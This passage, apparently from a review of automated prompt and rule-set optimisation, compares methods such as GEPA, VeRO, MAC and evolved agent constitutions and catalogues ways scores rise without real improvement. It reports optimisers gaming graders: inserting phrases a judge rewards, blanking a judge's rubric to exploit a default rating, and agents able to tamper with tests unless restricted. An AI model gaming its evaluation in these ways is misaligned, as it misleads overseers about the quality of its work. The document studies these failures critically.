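None of the six benchmarks tests whether a system follows an organisation's rulebook. IFBench comes fairly close, since it tests whether answers obey explicit instructions, and GEPA improved least on it with both models, gaining 1.7 points with Qwen3 8B and 4.9 with GPT-4.1 Mini. On PUPA, the privacy benchmark, it gained 11 and 16 points. How much an optimiser would improve compliance with a real rulebook therefore probably depends a lot on the rules.

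Other researchers have had mixed results with GEPA. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) found that it raised a DeepSeek model's accuracy on 500 maths problems from 85.2% to 90.8%, although this came from a single optimisation run. The run needed only two successful revisions, and much of the text they added was about how to write the answer, such as putting it in a box and giving exact values instead of decimals. The score required an exact match with the stored answer, so some of the gain may have come from better formatting rather than better mathematics. *SPLICE* notes that on SST-5, a test of judging the sentiment of film reviews, GEPA's published score of 42.0 is lower than the unoptimised prompt's 44.6.

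Prompts also tend to grow as the search continues. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026), a prompt for a coding agent went from 5 lines to 103 after one phase of optimisation and 195 after another, and the additions were mostly lessons from particular tasks. *ESPO* (2026) describes this as a general weakness of evolutionary search, because each round tends to append rules and caveats. Its own method groups the errors before proposing any edits. Starting from a deliberately weak prompt, it averaged 74.7% on seven benchmarks, compared with 70.9% for GEPA, and its prompts were 47% shorter. Growth makes a governance prompt harder to review, because someone who can read 5 lines closely probably won't read 195 as closely after every run.

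Agrawal and colleagues also ran GEPA with the score reversed, so that it searched for prompts that made the model fail. The prompts still had to describe the task correctly. The search produced instructions scattered with trivia, such as the fact that honey never spoils, which cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME-2025 from 76% to 10%. Most of the answers ended with the placeholder copied from the formatting rule instead of a number. The researchers present this as a way to find weaknesses before deployment. It also shows how much the result depends on the score, since reversing the score made the same search produce much worse prompts instead of better ones.

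### Whether simpler search is enough

GEPA's pool and selection rule add complexity that may not always improve results. *Naive Prompt Optimization* (Chang and Chen, 2026) tests a method with neither. It keeps one prompt, runs it, gives the feedback to a "teacher" model, and continues from the teacher's revision. Chang and Chen report that this method matched or beat GEPA with fewer rollouts, and that its advantage grew with stronger teachers. The two methods were roughly level in interactive games, and GRPO did better on some tasks. Chang and Chen call their results preliminary.

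These findings seem to conflict with Agrawal and colleagues' test of selection rules, in which keeping a varied pool doubled the gain. The difference may come from the model that writes the revisions. Their test used Qwen3 8B, and a small model can easily misread a failure and get stuck refining a poor idea. A pool provides other starting points. Chang and Chen explain their own results by saying that these are less necessary when the teacher usually diagnoses the failure correctly.

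*Lineage Is Memory* (2026) also supports simpler search. With GPT-4.1 Mini, its method, which works mainly from one parent prompt, solved the tuning cases at least as often as GEPA on four of the five main tasks and less often on the fifth. Over all seven tasks, a typical run used 2.2 to 3.4 times fewer tokens than GEPA with early stopping. GEPA used 85% to 98% of its tokens for scoring candidates and only 2% to 15% for analysing failures. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that most of their rollouts go on selection, and suggest using fewer selection cases.

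For some builders, running time matters more than token use. *Batching the Reflective Optimization Loop* (2026) had GEPA propose several revisions in parallel and cut running time by a factor of about 3 to 4, mostly without loss of quality.

A simpler search still needs a reliable score. Naive Prompt Optimization revises a single prompt, so it has no pool of alternatives to fall back on if the feedback is misleading. A strong teacher is also better at working out what the grader rewards, whether or not that is what the rule-makers wanted.

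### Coding agents that edit the files

GEPA follows a fixed sequence of steps and uses a language model only to write the revisions. A coding agent can instead run the whole loop, reading the logs, deciding what to change and editing the files.

Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch project popularised a very simple form of this search in 2026. An agent edits the training code for a small language model, trains the model for a few minutes, and measures its error on text that was not used for training. The agent keeps the change if the error has fallen and otherwise restores the old file. It can repeat this overnight without supervision. To apply the method to a governance prompt, someone only has to replace the training code with the prompt and the error with the compliance score.

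Replacing the error on unseen text with a judge's pass rate makes the loop's score easier to inflate. Fixed code computes the error, which is hard to lower without making the model better at predicting text. One added sentence can raise a judge's pass rate, as it did in the refund shop. The autoresearch pattern uses a single number with no other evidence, so it depends on that number being very hard to fake.

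*The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026) illustrates what an agent can do beyond following a fixed procedure. On a set of questions that need several documents to answer, the agent read through 126 failures before it changed anything. It attributed 68 to wrong reasoning and 57 to wordiness, with some overlap. One wordy answer was "No, only Terence Fisher was a British film director", where the stored answer was simply "no". The agent then told the model to answer with the shortest possible phrase, and accuracy reached 66%. Whether such an edit improves the answers depends on what users need, since a person might well prefer the full sentence.

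The agents in that study could also use everything they had learned to choose the final prompt, instead of taking the top-scoring one. In one run, the agent submitted a prompt it had never validated, which got 52.0% on the test, against 49.3% for the best validated prompt. The difference is four answers out of 150 test cases, too few to recommend the practice.

An agent that can edit files might also edit the tests. Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026), in *VeRO*, built a controlled environment to prevent this. They work at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations for AI developers. They report that without such controls, agents can contaminate the evaluation and overrun the budget. VeRO imposes three main kinds of rule:

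- **Versioning.** Every change to a file automatically becomes a saved version, so a person can see exactly what changed and the agent can return to any earlier state.
- **Budget.** The agent has to request each evaluation through a tool that counts them and refuses further requests once the allowance has gone. In the main experiment the allowance was eight.
- **Permissions.** The agent cannot read the test data, alter the evaluation code, or swap the system's model for a stronger one.

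Within these limits, the agent may use any search method. The researchers had agents improve a system built on GPT-4.1 Mini across five tasks, with three runs per task. The table covers the configurations that used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the optimiser. It also gives the scores for TAU-Bench Retail, a customer-service benchmark and the closest of the five tasks to a refund assistant.

| What did the editing | Average of five tasks | TAU-Bench Retail |
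|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting system) | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Claude Code alone | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| Claude Code with VeRO's tools | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| GEPA | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| VeRO's agent, limited to prompts, tool descriptions and settings | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| VeRO's agent, free to edit all the code | 0.61 | 0.55 |

GEPA and the limited agent could change the same things and reached the same average. The agent that could also edit the tools and control logic did better, especially on the customer-service task. For a shop with a similar assistant, this suggests that rewording the rules may achieve less than changing the code around them, for example by making the look-up automatic. However, there were only three runs per task, and even the strongest configuration barely improved the science and maths tasks.

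Even when agents could change anything, more than half of the changes they attempted after the first phase of a run involved prompts. Ursekar and colleagues suggest that the agents often fell back on changing the wording when a more ambitious change had failed.

VeRO's rules protect the score from tampering, but they don't check whether an untampered score is correct. An agent could write the stock phrase into the refund shop's prompt without breaking any of these rules.

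### OpenAI's loop for drug documents

OpenAI's *Self-Evolving Agents*, a tutorial written with the consultancy Bain, applies an automated loop to regulated documentation. The system summarises sections of the kind of technical file that companies submit to the US Food and Drug Administration, in this case for an injected imaging drug. It starts from a two-sentence prompt asking for a summary. Four graders score each result from 0 to 1.

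| Grader | What it rewards | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical names | Exact copies of the chemical names in the section | 0.80 |
| Length | Closeness to 100 words | 0.85 |
| Similarity | Closeness of the summary to the section, by a standard text measure | 0.85 |
| Judge | Preservation of the important technical facts | 0.85 |

A summary is acceptable if it passes at least three of the four graders or its average score is at least 0.85. Otherwise, a model rewrites the prompt and the system tries the same section again, up to three times. The new prompt replaces the old one immediately, without any check that it scores higher.

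Under this rule, a prompt can pass with a lower average score than one that failed. In one section of the published log, the original prompt averaged 0.805 and failed. Its first rewrite averaged 0.720 and also failed. The second rewrite averaged 0.762 but passed, because it failed at most one grader, while the original must have failed at least two.

After five rewrites, the loop's final prompt averaged 0.802 over three sections. The original had averaged 0.805 on the only section where the loop used it. OpenAI concludes from the output that the self-evolving prompt "worked", but showing that either prompt is better would require running both on the same sections. According to the explanation, the loop finally restores the prompt with the highest cumulative score, but the code restores the most recent one to pass. Choosing by cumulative score would favour prompts that stay in use for more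 sections, because each section adds points.

The final prompt effectively rules out summarising, because it forbids paraphrasing, omission and synthesis and requires output "identical in informational content and structure to the input". This is partly because the fixed instruction to the rewriting model asked for prompts that preserve all explicit information. The graders also reward copying. A word-for-word copy of a section would score 1 for chemical names, 1 for similarity, and probably close to 1 from the judge, whose rubric penalises missing facts but not excess length. A copy of more than 220 words would score 0 for length, which would bring the average to about 0.75, but it would still pass because three graders out of four are enough.

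The last section in the log averaged exactly 0.750 and passed. The log gives no breakdown by grader, so this may be a coincidence.

OpenAI also included a stricter loop, which adopts a rewrite only if the resulting summary passes all four graders. That run ended with a prompt for a brief summary that leaves out unnecessary details. Requiring a pass from every grader is a plausible reason for the better result, although the starting prompt was slightly different and there was only one run.

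The tutorial's third approach is GEPA. OpenAI writes that it trained candidates on one dataset and validated them on another, and that this gave clearer evidence of performance. But in the code, the selection cases are the first tenth of the dataset that also supplies the feedback cases. According to the log, there were three selection cases, and their average score rose from 0.218 to 0.235. OpenAI deliberately kept the budget small for a demonstration. The resulting prompt includes an instruction to write a real summary, but it sets a default length of about 60 words. The length grader would give a summary of that length 0.80, just under its pass mark.

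None of the four graders checks compliance with regulations. The tutorial describes a separate compliance checker, which compares summaries with an FDA regulation, but leaves it out of the automated loop. The loop can therefore accept a summary that has the right names, length, wording and facts but is unfit for a regulated file. For real use, OpenAI advises adding guardrails and having a person approve new prompts.

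Averaging the scores of several graders lets the optimiser give up one requirement to gain on the others, which is a particular problem when that requirement is a rule the organisation has to follow. *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (2026) avoids this by keeping business rules out of the average. LinkedIn's optimiser combines and mutates a population of prompts, varying features such as tone, tool use and reply structure. A prompt that violates a business rule either scores zero or is filtered out before selection, so a gain in accuracy cannot make up for the violation. The paper describes this as preserving the required behaviour "by construction", but that holds only for violations the filter can recognise.

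## Learning and evolving explicit rule sets

GEPA can replace a whole prompt in one step, so a reviewer has to compare two long texts to see what changed. An optimiser working on a constitution can instead add, edit or delete one rule at a time.

### What single-rule changes make easier and harder

Every accepted change to a rule leaves a record of the old wording, the new wording, and the score before and after. If the latest version of rule 7 is a mistake, a person can restore the old wording without losing a later improvement to rule 12. A program can also switch off one rule at a time and rerun the tests to measure what each rule contributes.

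But rules affect one another. Suppose the refund shop's optimiser adds the rule "Refund faulty goods at once", and a customer then returns a faulty £300 coffee machine. The new rule requires the assistant to pay immediately, but rule 3 requires it to pass any refund above £200 to a member of staff. Each rule looks sensible on its own, and a reviewer who reads only the new one will miss the conflict. An order of priority that ranked the £200 limit higher would settle it.

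Deleting rules carries a different risk. *RuleChef* (Kovács, Verdha and Recski, 2026) describes a system that learns rules for finding names, dates and similar items in text. The rules tested in the paper are regular expressions, text patterns that ordinary code matches against a document, so code can measure exactly what each rule does. At the end of a run, the system tests the set without each rule in turn and drops any rule whose absence does not lower the score. This is a good way to remove unnecessary text patterns, but the same policy could remove a protection from a governance prompt.

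Suppose none of the shop's 40 tuning cases involves a refund above £200. Deleting rule 3 then leaves the score at 28 of 40, and an acceptance gate that allows ties, as Wahi's does, would approve the deletion. A gate that demands a higher score would approve it too if the shorter prompt happened to fix one unrelated conversation. Such gaps are likely for rare events. If a rule matters in one conversation out of 100, the chance that 40 randomly chosen conversations include no such case is

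$$0.99^{40} \approx 0.67$$

At least one optimiser in production use has deleted correct rules. Before accepting a deletion, a builder therefore needs test cases for the situation the rule covers, even if that situation is rare.

### How MAC learns a constitution

Thareja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *MAC* (short for Multi-Agent Constitution Learning), build a constitution one rule at a time from labelled examples. Their main task is to mark the private information in a document. MAC starts with an empty constitution and uses four agents, each a language model with a prompt for one job:

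1. The Annotator reads eight documents with the current constitution and lists the phrases it considers private.
2. A program compares the list with the correct labels, collects the missed phrases and false alarms, and calculates a score.
3. The Decision agent sees the current rules, the error counts and a sample of the errors. It chooses to add, edit or remove a rule, and gives a reason.
4. For an addition, the Creator writes one new rule. For an edit, the Editor revises the rule that the Decision agent picked.
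5. The Annotator marks the same eight documents again under the changed constitution. MAC keeps the change only if the score has risen. Otherwise it tries again a limited number of times, with more randomness in the wording.

After every five batches, the program also scores the constitution on 16 validation documents, and at the end it returns the highest-scoring version.

The score is F1, which combines precision (the share of marked phrases that really are private) with recall (the share of private phrases that the Annotator marked):

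$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Only exact matches count. If the label is "Smith" and the Annotator marks "Mr Smith", it has made one false alarm and one miss.

Step 5 tests each change only on the eight documents that prompted it, so a rule that suits only those documents can pass, and so can a deletion that harms only documents outside the batch. One published Decision agent output removes the first rule because dates and places had caused many false alarms. The removal may be correct, but eight documents are weak evidence that nothing else depended on the rule. Validation chooses between whole constitutions and does not test each change.

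Kovács and colleagues ran RuleChef with and without a held-out test for each change. For dates, codes and quantities, the first set of rules had an F1 of 74.2. Refining it without the held-out test lowered F1 to 63.2, while refining it with the test raised F1 to 83.5. The effect is large, but it is only a rough guide to how much such tests matter for governance rules, because the runs vary and RuleChef's rules are text patterns.

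For MAC, Thareja and colleagues took 192 documents from each of three sources: European Court of Human Rights judgments, clinical documents, and conversations with AI assistants, which served as the finance set. They used 160 documents from each source for learning, 16 for validation and 16 for the final test. The agents ran on Qwen 2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

A rule learned from the court judgments shows the format at its best, because a lawyer could read it and object to it within a minute. The rule marks specific dates as private when they concern personal events such as births and deaths, and leaves general references unmarked. It gives "22 August 2003" as an example to mark and "on a day in June" as one to leave.

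Other learned rules are less consistent. In one constitution from the smallest model, the first rule excludes months from what counts as private, while the second gives "15 December 2004" as a date to mark. The clinical rules closely follow their labels, which treat 55% of all characters as private, and the 14-billion-parameter model learned to mark diagnoses, procedures and medical equipment. The F1 score does not measure whether a hospital would want that policy.

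The baselines included GEPA, MIPRO (the method behind MIPROv2), and off-the-shelf taggers such as Microsoft's Presidio. MAC beat both prompt optimisers in eight of the nine combinations of model and domain. The table gives the test scores for the largest model. The table's last column comes from a later experiment that added retrieved examples to the prompt. The runs in that experiment with no added examples should be equivalent to plain MAC.

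| Documents | GEPA | MIPRO | MAC, main result | MAC, no added examples (two runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court judgments | 50.1 | 44.3 | 67.3 | 73.4 and 72.2 |
| Finance | 28.8 | 26.8 | 45.5 | 48.5 and 48.5 |
| Clinical | 16.8 | 20.6 | 26.7 | 16.2 and 16.3 |

MAC's lead looks reliable for the court and finance documents. For the clinical documents, it disappears in the later runs. It also disappears with the 7-billion-parameter model, whose score drops from 20.1 to about 10. Scores can easily vary this much on a test set of 16 documents.

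The budgets may also have favoured MAC. Thareja and colleagues allowed each optimiser 480 runs, which for MAC is three passes over 160 documents. But step 5 runs each batch a second time, so MAC's actual total is closer to 960 runs, before retries and validation. GEPA's limit of 480 applied to every scored run.

According to the abstract, MAC performs comparably to supervised fine-tuning (training on correct answers) and GRPO without changing the model's weights. With the smallest model on the court documents, plain MAC scored 36.0, close to GRPO's 39.7 but far below supervised fine-tuning's 56.6. A variant called MAC+ reached 59.0, but it fine-tunes the agents.

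MAC also improved a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy at calling software tools from 82% to 87.5%, compared with 86% for GEPA. Besides reporting these scores, the researchers counted rules and characters and had another model compare the agents' outputs. MAC's prompts were about 30% shorter than GEPA's and contained nine rules on average. The researchers did not test whether people can audit the rules more easily, which they say would need a user study. The Annotator sometimes cites a rule number for each phrase it marks, which helps a reader trace a decision, but the model writes those citations itself and nothing confirms that the cited rule caused the decision.

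### Evolving rules for a simulated society

MAC learned from correct labels. *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (Kumar, Saito and colleagues, 2026) searched for rules for a group of agents, where there are no labelled answers and rules are scored by how well the group does.

Their society has six language-model agents on a grid of 36 squares. One team of three needs 150 units of wood to build a shelter, and the other needs 120 units of stone and 30 of gems to build a market. Agents see only the squares around them. Each turn, an agent can take one action, such as moving, gathering, depositing, sending a message, attacking or stealing. All six follow the same constitution. Every ten turns, an "Overseer" removes the agent that has deposited the least, so only two agents remain after the 40th and last turn.

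The stability score of a run is

$$S = \max(0,\; 0.5P + 0.3V - 0.2C)$$

where $P$ is the average completion of the two projects, $V$ is the share of agents still alive, and $C$ measures attacks and thefts. Kumar and colleagues included $V$ to protect the worst-off. But the Overseer always removes four agents, so $V$ is one third for every constitution under which the agents don't kill one another. It adds the same 0.1 each time and caps the score at 0.6, which left the search only productivity and conflict to improve.

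The search began with a hostile constitution that told agents to sabotage, hoard and look after themselves. It ran for 30 rounds with three separate populations, called islands, of up to ten constitutions each. A language model received a constitution with its score, productivity and conflict rate, and wrote a new version, which the program tested in two simulations. Every five rounds, the best 20% on each island moved to the next, so that good ideas could spread without all the islands converging on them immediately. Three runs with one island had best scores of 0.255, 0.364 and 0.536, while two runs with three islands reached 0.530 and 0.577.

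The winning constitution has seven rules in order of priority:

1. Deposit any resource your team needs immediately.
2. Keep your deposits above those of the lowest teammate.
3. Gather needed resources when you are carrying none.
4. Move towards whatever your team lacks most.
5. Give surplus resources to nearby teammates.
6. Broadcast a location only if it holds at least two needed resources.
7. Do not attack or steal unless another agent has attacked you in the same turn.

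Kumar and colleagues compared it with the hostile starting rules, with three human-written rules (be helpful, be harmless, be honest), and with five rules written by Claude Opus 4.5. "Social actions" are messages and gifts.

| Constitution | Stability score | Productivity | Conflict | Social actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 0.000 | 26% | 100% | 10.2% |
| Human-written | 0.249 | 30% | 0% | 62.2% |
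| Written by Claude | 0.332 | 51% | 9% | 54.7% |
| Evolved | 0.556 | 91% | 0% | 0.9% |

The evolved rule set's score is an average of ten runs. Two come from the search, which tends to inflate the winner's score, but the other eight scored close to those two.

The table also shows how the improvement happened. Under the human-written rules, agents spent most of their turns announcing plans. One agent holding wood reasoned that honesty meant sharing information, so it broadcast a message instead of depositing the wood. The instruction "Deposit first" does not allow that interpretation. This is good evidence that specific instructions work better than broad principles when the task is narrow and the score measures output.

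The result is weaker evidence that evolution beats human or one-shot design. According to the paper, Claude knew the objective, but the published prompt describes only the game, omits the stability formula and includes the line "There is no explicit winner." The optimiser received the results of each attempt and could try again. A fairer comparison would be with a person who had the formula and the same number of simulations.

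The 91% productivity figure is also hard to reconcile with the published rules of the game. An agent gathers one unit per turn, and the projects need 300 units. With one agent leaving every ten turns, the society has 60 + 50 + 40 + 30 = 180 actions, so it could gather at most 180 units even if it did nothing else. The ranking of the constitutions may well hold, since the same code scored them all.

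The wording of the evolved rules reflects what the score rewarded. The full text of rule 7 adds that "Minimizing conflict protects score", and it permits retaliation, which the human-written rules did not. None of the seven rules calls for honesty, and the score has no term for it. Kumar and colleagues also measured how agents divided their actions and how quickly they deposited what they gathered. These measurements explain the score, but they don't test whether the society is better in ways the formula leaves out. Kumar and colleagues did not try the rules in a different environment.

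### Two factions, three targets

Their follow-up study changed the target itself. Kumar, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game*, put three agents in a Blue faction and three in a Red one, each with its own constitution. Blue started with cooperative rules and Red with hostile or selfish ones. For 30 generations, the optimiser revised one faction's rules against the other's current rules, except in some experiments that held Blue fixed. Both factions had a stability score much like the earlier one, $S$, but the optimiser pursued one of three targets:

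| Target | What the optimiser raises |
|---|---|
| Own score | $S_{own}$ |
| Advantage | $S_{own} - S_{opponent}$ |
| Opponent's failure (Red only) | $1 - S_{opponent}$ |

In a larger version of the grid world, without the Overseer, optimising Red's constitution for Red's own score made Red peaceful. Red's first constitution included instructions to sabotage Blue, but damaging Blue did not raise Red's score, so the search found rules for building instead. Red's score rose from 0.48 to a peak of 0.60, while Blue, which kept the winning constitution from the earlier study, scored between 0.65 and 0.73. Although the experiment was set up as a contest, the correlation between the two scores was only 0.088.

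The advantage target produced hostility. When Blue kept its fixed constitution, Red never overtook it in 30 generations. When both constitutions could evolve, the factions were roughly level on average, but their scores were much lower. Blue finished at 0.19 and Red at 0.38, after Blue's score had fallen below zero in some generations. An advantage target rewards lowering the opponent's score as much as raising one's own, so a rule that hurts both sides can win if it hurts the opponent more.

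With the third target, Red got better at hunting Blue and then worse, with its score peaking at 0.871 in generation 5 and falling to 0.508 by generation 30. Its constitution grew from five rules to eight or nine, and its productivity rose. The researchers interpret this as a return of gathering and building rules, which the target did not reward. They attribute the decline to noisy scores from running only two simulations per constitution, and to the writing model's tendency to write productive rules. With five simulations per constitution, the decline disappeared and Red finished at 0.825. A hand-written program of about 20 lines that only chased and attacked the nearest opponent scored a perfect 1.0.

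The public goods game gives a cleaner comparison between targets. Players put money into a shared pot, which the game multiplies by 1.5 and divides equally among all six, so each player does best by keeping their money while others contribute. Under the own-score target, both factions converged at about 0.78. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to the shared pot and to Blue's ability to punish free-riders, but the scoring formula alone could explain it. In this game, the formula rewards use of the pot, penalises free-riding within the faction, and gives no credit for money kept. The maximum score is 0.8, and free-riding can only lower a faction's score. That would also explain why the result hardly changed when the researchers varied the multiplier from 1.2 to 3.

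When Red's target was Blue's failure, Blue's score stayed near 0.20 instead. However, this run needs checking because Red's own reported score reaches 0.823, above the formula's maximum. In generations 2 to 10, both factions scored zero because the writing model had produced constitutions with code errors that stopped them from loading. Some of these broken files were still selected as parents of the next generation. Red's target may have helped them, since a Blue score of zero gives Red a perfect 1 − 0 = 1.

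The study reports both factions' stability scores under every target, so readers can see how a score changed when it was not the target. Most optimisation studies report only the score they optimise. But the main results come from single runs with two simulations per constitution, and the researchers did not test the evolved rules against new opponents.

Changing the odds of a successful attack in the game had a larger effect than many generations of rewriting the constitutions. The researchers altered the game so that a lone attack succeeded 5% of the time instead of 25%, while an attack with an ally beside the target succeeded 60% of the time. Red's average advantage against the fixed Blue constitution fell from −0.27 to −0.66. A payment limit in a governance scaffold also acts from outside the constitution.

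### Rewording constraints at Capital One

An optimiser that cannot add or delete rules avoids some of these risks. Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the bank Capital One describe one in *Enhancing LLM Instruction Following*. It can only rephrase, split, merge or reorder constraints.

The experiments used 500 writing tasks from InfoBench, a benchmark that supplies a list of yes-or-no questions for judging each answer. A model turned every question into an instruction. For example, "Is the generated text a post title?" became "Ensure the generated text is a post title". Llama 3.1 8B or Mixtral 8x7B then wrote three answers per task, and Llama 3.3 70B graded each answer from 0 to 10 on every question. Llama 3.3 70B also planned and wrote the edits. The loop ran for up to five cycles, with three alternative edits in each.

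| Average compliance score | Mixtral 8x7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Task description only | 81.9% | 82.6% |
| With the list of constraints | 91.6% | 91.5% |
| Further gain from optimising the list | 5.4 points | 4.6 points |

Most of the improvement came from writing out the constraints, before any optimisation. These constraints restate the judge's questions, so the prompt contains exactly the criteria used for scoring. This works well only if the questions cover everything the user wants.

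About half the prompts already had perfect scores. Optimisation raised the score of 41% of all prompts with Mixtral and 35% with Llama, by about 13 points each on average. Some of this gain is probably luck, because the answers vary from one attempt to the next and the workflow returns whichever version of the prompt scored highest, or the original if none beat it. Edits that have no real effect can therefore raise the reported score but never lower it. Trying three edits per cycle instead of one raised the share of improved Mixtral prompts from 26% to 41%, which could mean better edits or more chances of a lucky score. Grading fresh answers to the final prompts would help distinguish real improvement from luck.

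Rewording can also change what a rule means. One task called for a paragraph that uses "odd-numbered sentences", which probably meant an odd number of sentences. The optimised version requires sentences numbered with odd integers, starting from 1, and no even-numbered ones. Together with a second edit, this raised the score by 37 points. The new instruction is clearer, but a user who wanted five ordinary sentences would get sentences numbered 1, 3, 5 and so on.

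Purpura and colleagues evaluated the finished answers only by the judge's score. They checked the judge against two people on 100 prompts. It agreed with them 81% and 79% of the time, while the two people agreed with each other 96% of the time. Because average scores were above 90%, raw agreement is a poor measure of how well the judge detects violations.

### Deriving a first rule set from documents

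Capital One's workflow needs a list of constraints before it can start, but many organisations' rules are scattered across design documents. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Kholkar and Ahuja, 2025) describes a way to collect these rules. Kholkar and Ahuja, who work at the data-storage company Pure Storage, tested the method on two of the company's internal projects, a human resources assistant and a tool for security staff. The method has no optimisation loop, and they mention prompt optimisation only as future work.

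A model reads the documents and code, picks out sentences that state a rule, and sorts them into four groups: acceptable inputs, unacceptable inputs, acceptable outputs and unacceptable outputs. A second model checks each rule. The system then links the rules to examples from the same documents and turns both into prompts for two classifiers, one to screen requests and one to screen answers. For instance, the human resources classifier lets an employee ask to update an address but blocks a message that contains the address itself. Security engineers can approve the prompts, edit them, or send them back.

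Kholkar and Ahuja compared the extracted rules with lists that security engineers had written. The best model, OpenAI's o1, found 53% of the rules for the human resources assistant and 19% for the security tool. No other model found more than 18% for either application. They then tested other models with the finished prompts on 100 inputs and 100 outputs per application. The best, GPT-4o, classified 68% to 73% correctly. These are 2024 models, and newer ones may well do better.

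The engineers asked for changes to both prompts and deployed them after minimal edits. This is slightly worrying, given how many rules the extraction had missed. A reviewer can easily correct a badly worded rule, but can add a missing one only by remembering it. An optimiser that starts from such a list may not find the missing rules either, because it learns only from failures in its tuning cases.

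## Ways the score rises while quality does not

An optimiser relies only on the scores it receives, so a scoring error can lead it to change the rules. Wahi gives the most detailed account of this in a field report that lists eleven ways evaluation failed in optimisation loops over several months of 2026.

The report covers ten test suites. Nine consist of contracts and compliance documents, and in the tenth a judge rates the quality of 54 code repositories. Most of the suites have fewer than 20 cases, all the models came from one proprietary family, and each pass rate comes from a single run. The report is a single-author preprint, and outsiders cannot rerun its internal systems. Wahi noted the failures while pursuing other goals, so the list does not show how common each one is. In about fifty rounds of optimisation, the automatic checks blocked or reversed 13 changes, and in a run on the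 100-case suite they found nothing to block. These limits cast more doubt on the percentages than on the mechanisms, because one well-documented incident is enough to show that a failure can happen.

### Judges that reward the wrong things

In the code suite, the judge gave high marks to tidy code with serious faults. One backend service reserved memory inside a busy loop and never released it, which would crash the service under sustained load. The judge gave it 4 out of 5 for robustness and praised its conventional naming, whereas a human expert gave it 1. A user-interface component that left event subscriptions open after it closed got 4 from the judge and 2 from the expert. A utility library contained login credentials for a live system and silently discarded every error. The judge gave it 4 and called the error handling defensive. That comment refers to the code that discards the errors,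 so telling the judge to read more carefully would probably not have helped.

These errors all run in the same direction, so they don't cancel out over many cases as random errors tend to. An optimiser that uses this judge's scores could raise them by adding instructions for neater names and more comments, without fixing any memory leaks.

In a contract suite, the judge failed an agent for not flagging a stray semicolon in a clause. The agent had flagged the clause's serious fault, an initial term of 36 months with automatic renewal, which the governing rules forbid. An optimiser that relies on this verdict might add a rule about punctuation.

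In the compliance suites, a judge also compares the agent's explanation with a human reviewer's. On one clause, the agent and the reviewer agreed that a revenue target did not belong in a services agreement. The agent explained that the contractor could not control revenue, while the reviewer explained that the document was the wrong type of contract. The judge failed the agent because its explanation lacked an expected phrase.

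A judge that looks for particular phrases will pass more explanations if the prompt puts those phrases into all of them. One of Wahi's optimisers made such an edit in the case behind the refund shop's stock phrase, and the pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0% with no gain in precision. Nothing in the earlier edits pointed the optimiser towards this weakness, and the edit broke none of the loop's rules.

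Those two percentages cannot both come from the full set of cases in any of the listed suites. They would match 3 of 13 and 12 of 15, for example, so the number of graded explanations probably changed between the runs. That change cannot explain such a large jump, but the jump may be based on very few cases.

The same thing happened when the loop tuned a judge instead of an agent. After tuning on 15 repositories, the judge matched the reference ratings exactly on 80% of them, but on only 51.9% of all 54. The two figures are not fully comparable, because people rated only 15 of the 54 repositories and a model calibrated against those ratings rated the rest.

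### Scoring programs that reward broken output

The program that collects the judge's verdicts is also part of the score. In an early prototype, Wahi had an optimiser rewrite the prompt of the judge that rated code. The loop kept whichever version had the lowest mean absolute error, which is the average distance between the judge's ratings $\hat{y}_i$ and the reference ratings $y_i$:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\hat{y}_i - y_i|$$

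The optimiser proposed a version of the judge's prompt that replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder. With no criteria to apply, the judge wrote free text without any of the expected rating fields. The program could not read the ratings, so it silently entered a default of 3 for every rating. The error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the acceptance gate promoted the prompt.

An invented example shows how a constant can beat a judge that does some useful work:

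| Repository | Human rating | Judge with rubric | Default rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| **Mean absolute error** | | **1.75** | **1.00** |

The judge's ratings are too high, but they correctly place A as the worst and B as the next worst. The default rating of 3 doesn't distinguish between any of them, yet its error is much lower than the judge's because 3 is near the middle of the human ratings.

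The report is inconsistent about how this incident was discovered. According to the text, only a human audit caught it, but a table counts it among the changes that automatic checks rejected. The first version fits the rest of the account better, since the gate had promoted the prompt.

*Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes a similar fault in tests of an agent that converts database code from Oracle to PostgreSQL. One metric compared the outputs of the old and new code and gave two empty outputs a perfect similarity of 1.0. Oracle produced no output on 11 of the first 20 test units. An empty conversion outscored the real agent on every headline metric published up to then. Scoring a system that does nothing takes little effort and exposes this kind of fault before an optimiser finds it.

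Scoring programs can also reject good output. One edit in Wahi's loops changed the requested format, so the agent returned correct findings as a list. The scoring script was written for a different structure and crashed. The loop then either stopped or recorded a pass rate of 0% and discarded the edit, depending on how the surrounding program handled the crash.

A less obvious problem affected the check on whether the system had quoted the right passage. For a quoted passage $A$ and a reference passage $B$, the program divides the number of words they share by the number of words in either:

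$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

A quotation passes if the result is at least 0.5. If the reference has 40 different words and the agent quotes only the 18 that contain the violation, the result is 18/40 = 0.45 and the quotation fails. Quoting the whole passage plus 35 unrelated words would pass, with 40/75 = 0.53. The human reviewers accepted the shorter style, and some used it themselves. An optimiser could raise this score by telling the system to quote more text than necessary.

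The pass rate can also change while the graded work stays the same if a model is allowed to revise the grading criteria. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), models repeatedly revised checklists for grading reports without seeing any correct verdicts. One set of checklists initially passed 97.2% of correct reports. After Claude Opus revised them freely, they passed 5.6% in one run and 11.1% in another, mainly because Opus had added demands that reports recommend a remedy. The revised checklists caught more of the faulty reports, but they were useless because they failed nearly all the correct ones. In another set, Opus deleted a broad check for completeness, which it called vague, and detection of one class of fault fell from 100% to 25.0% and 8.3%.

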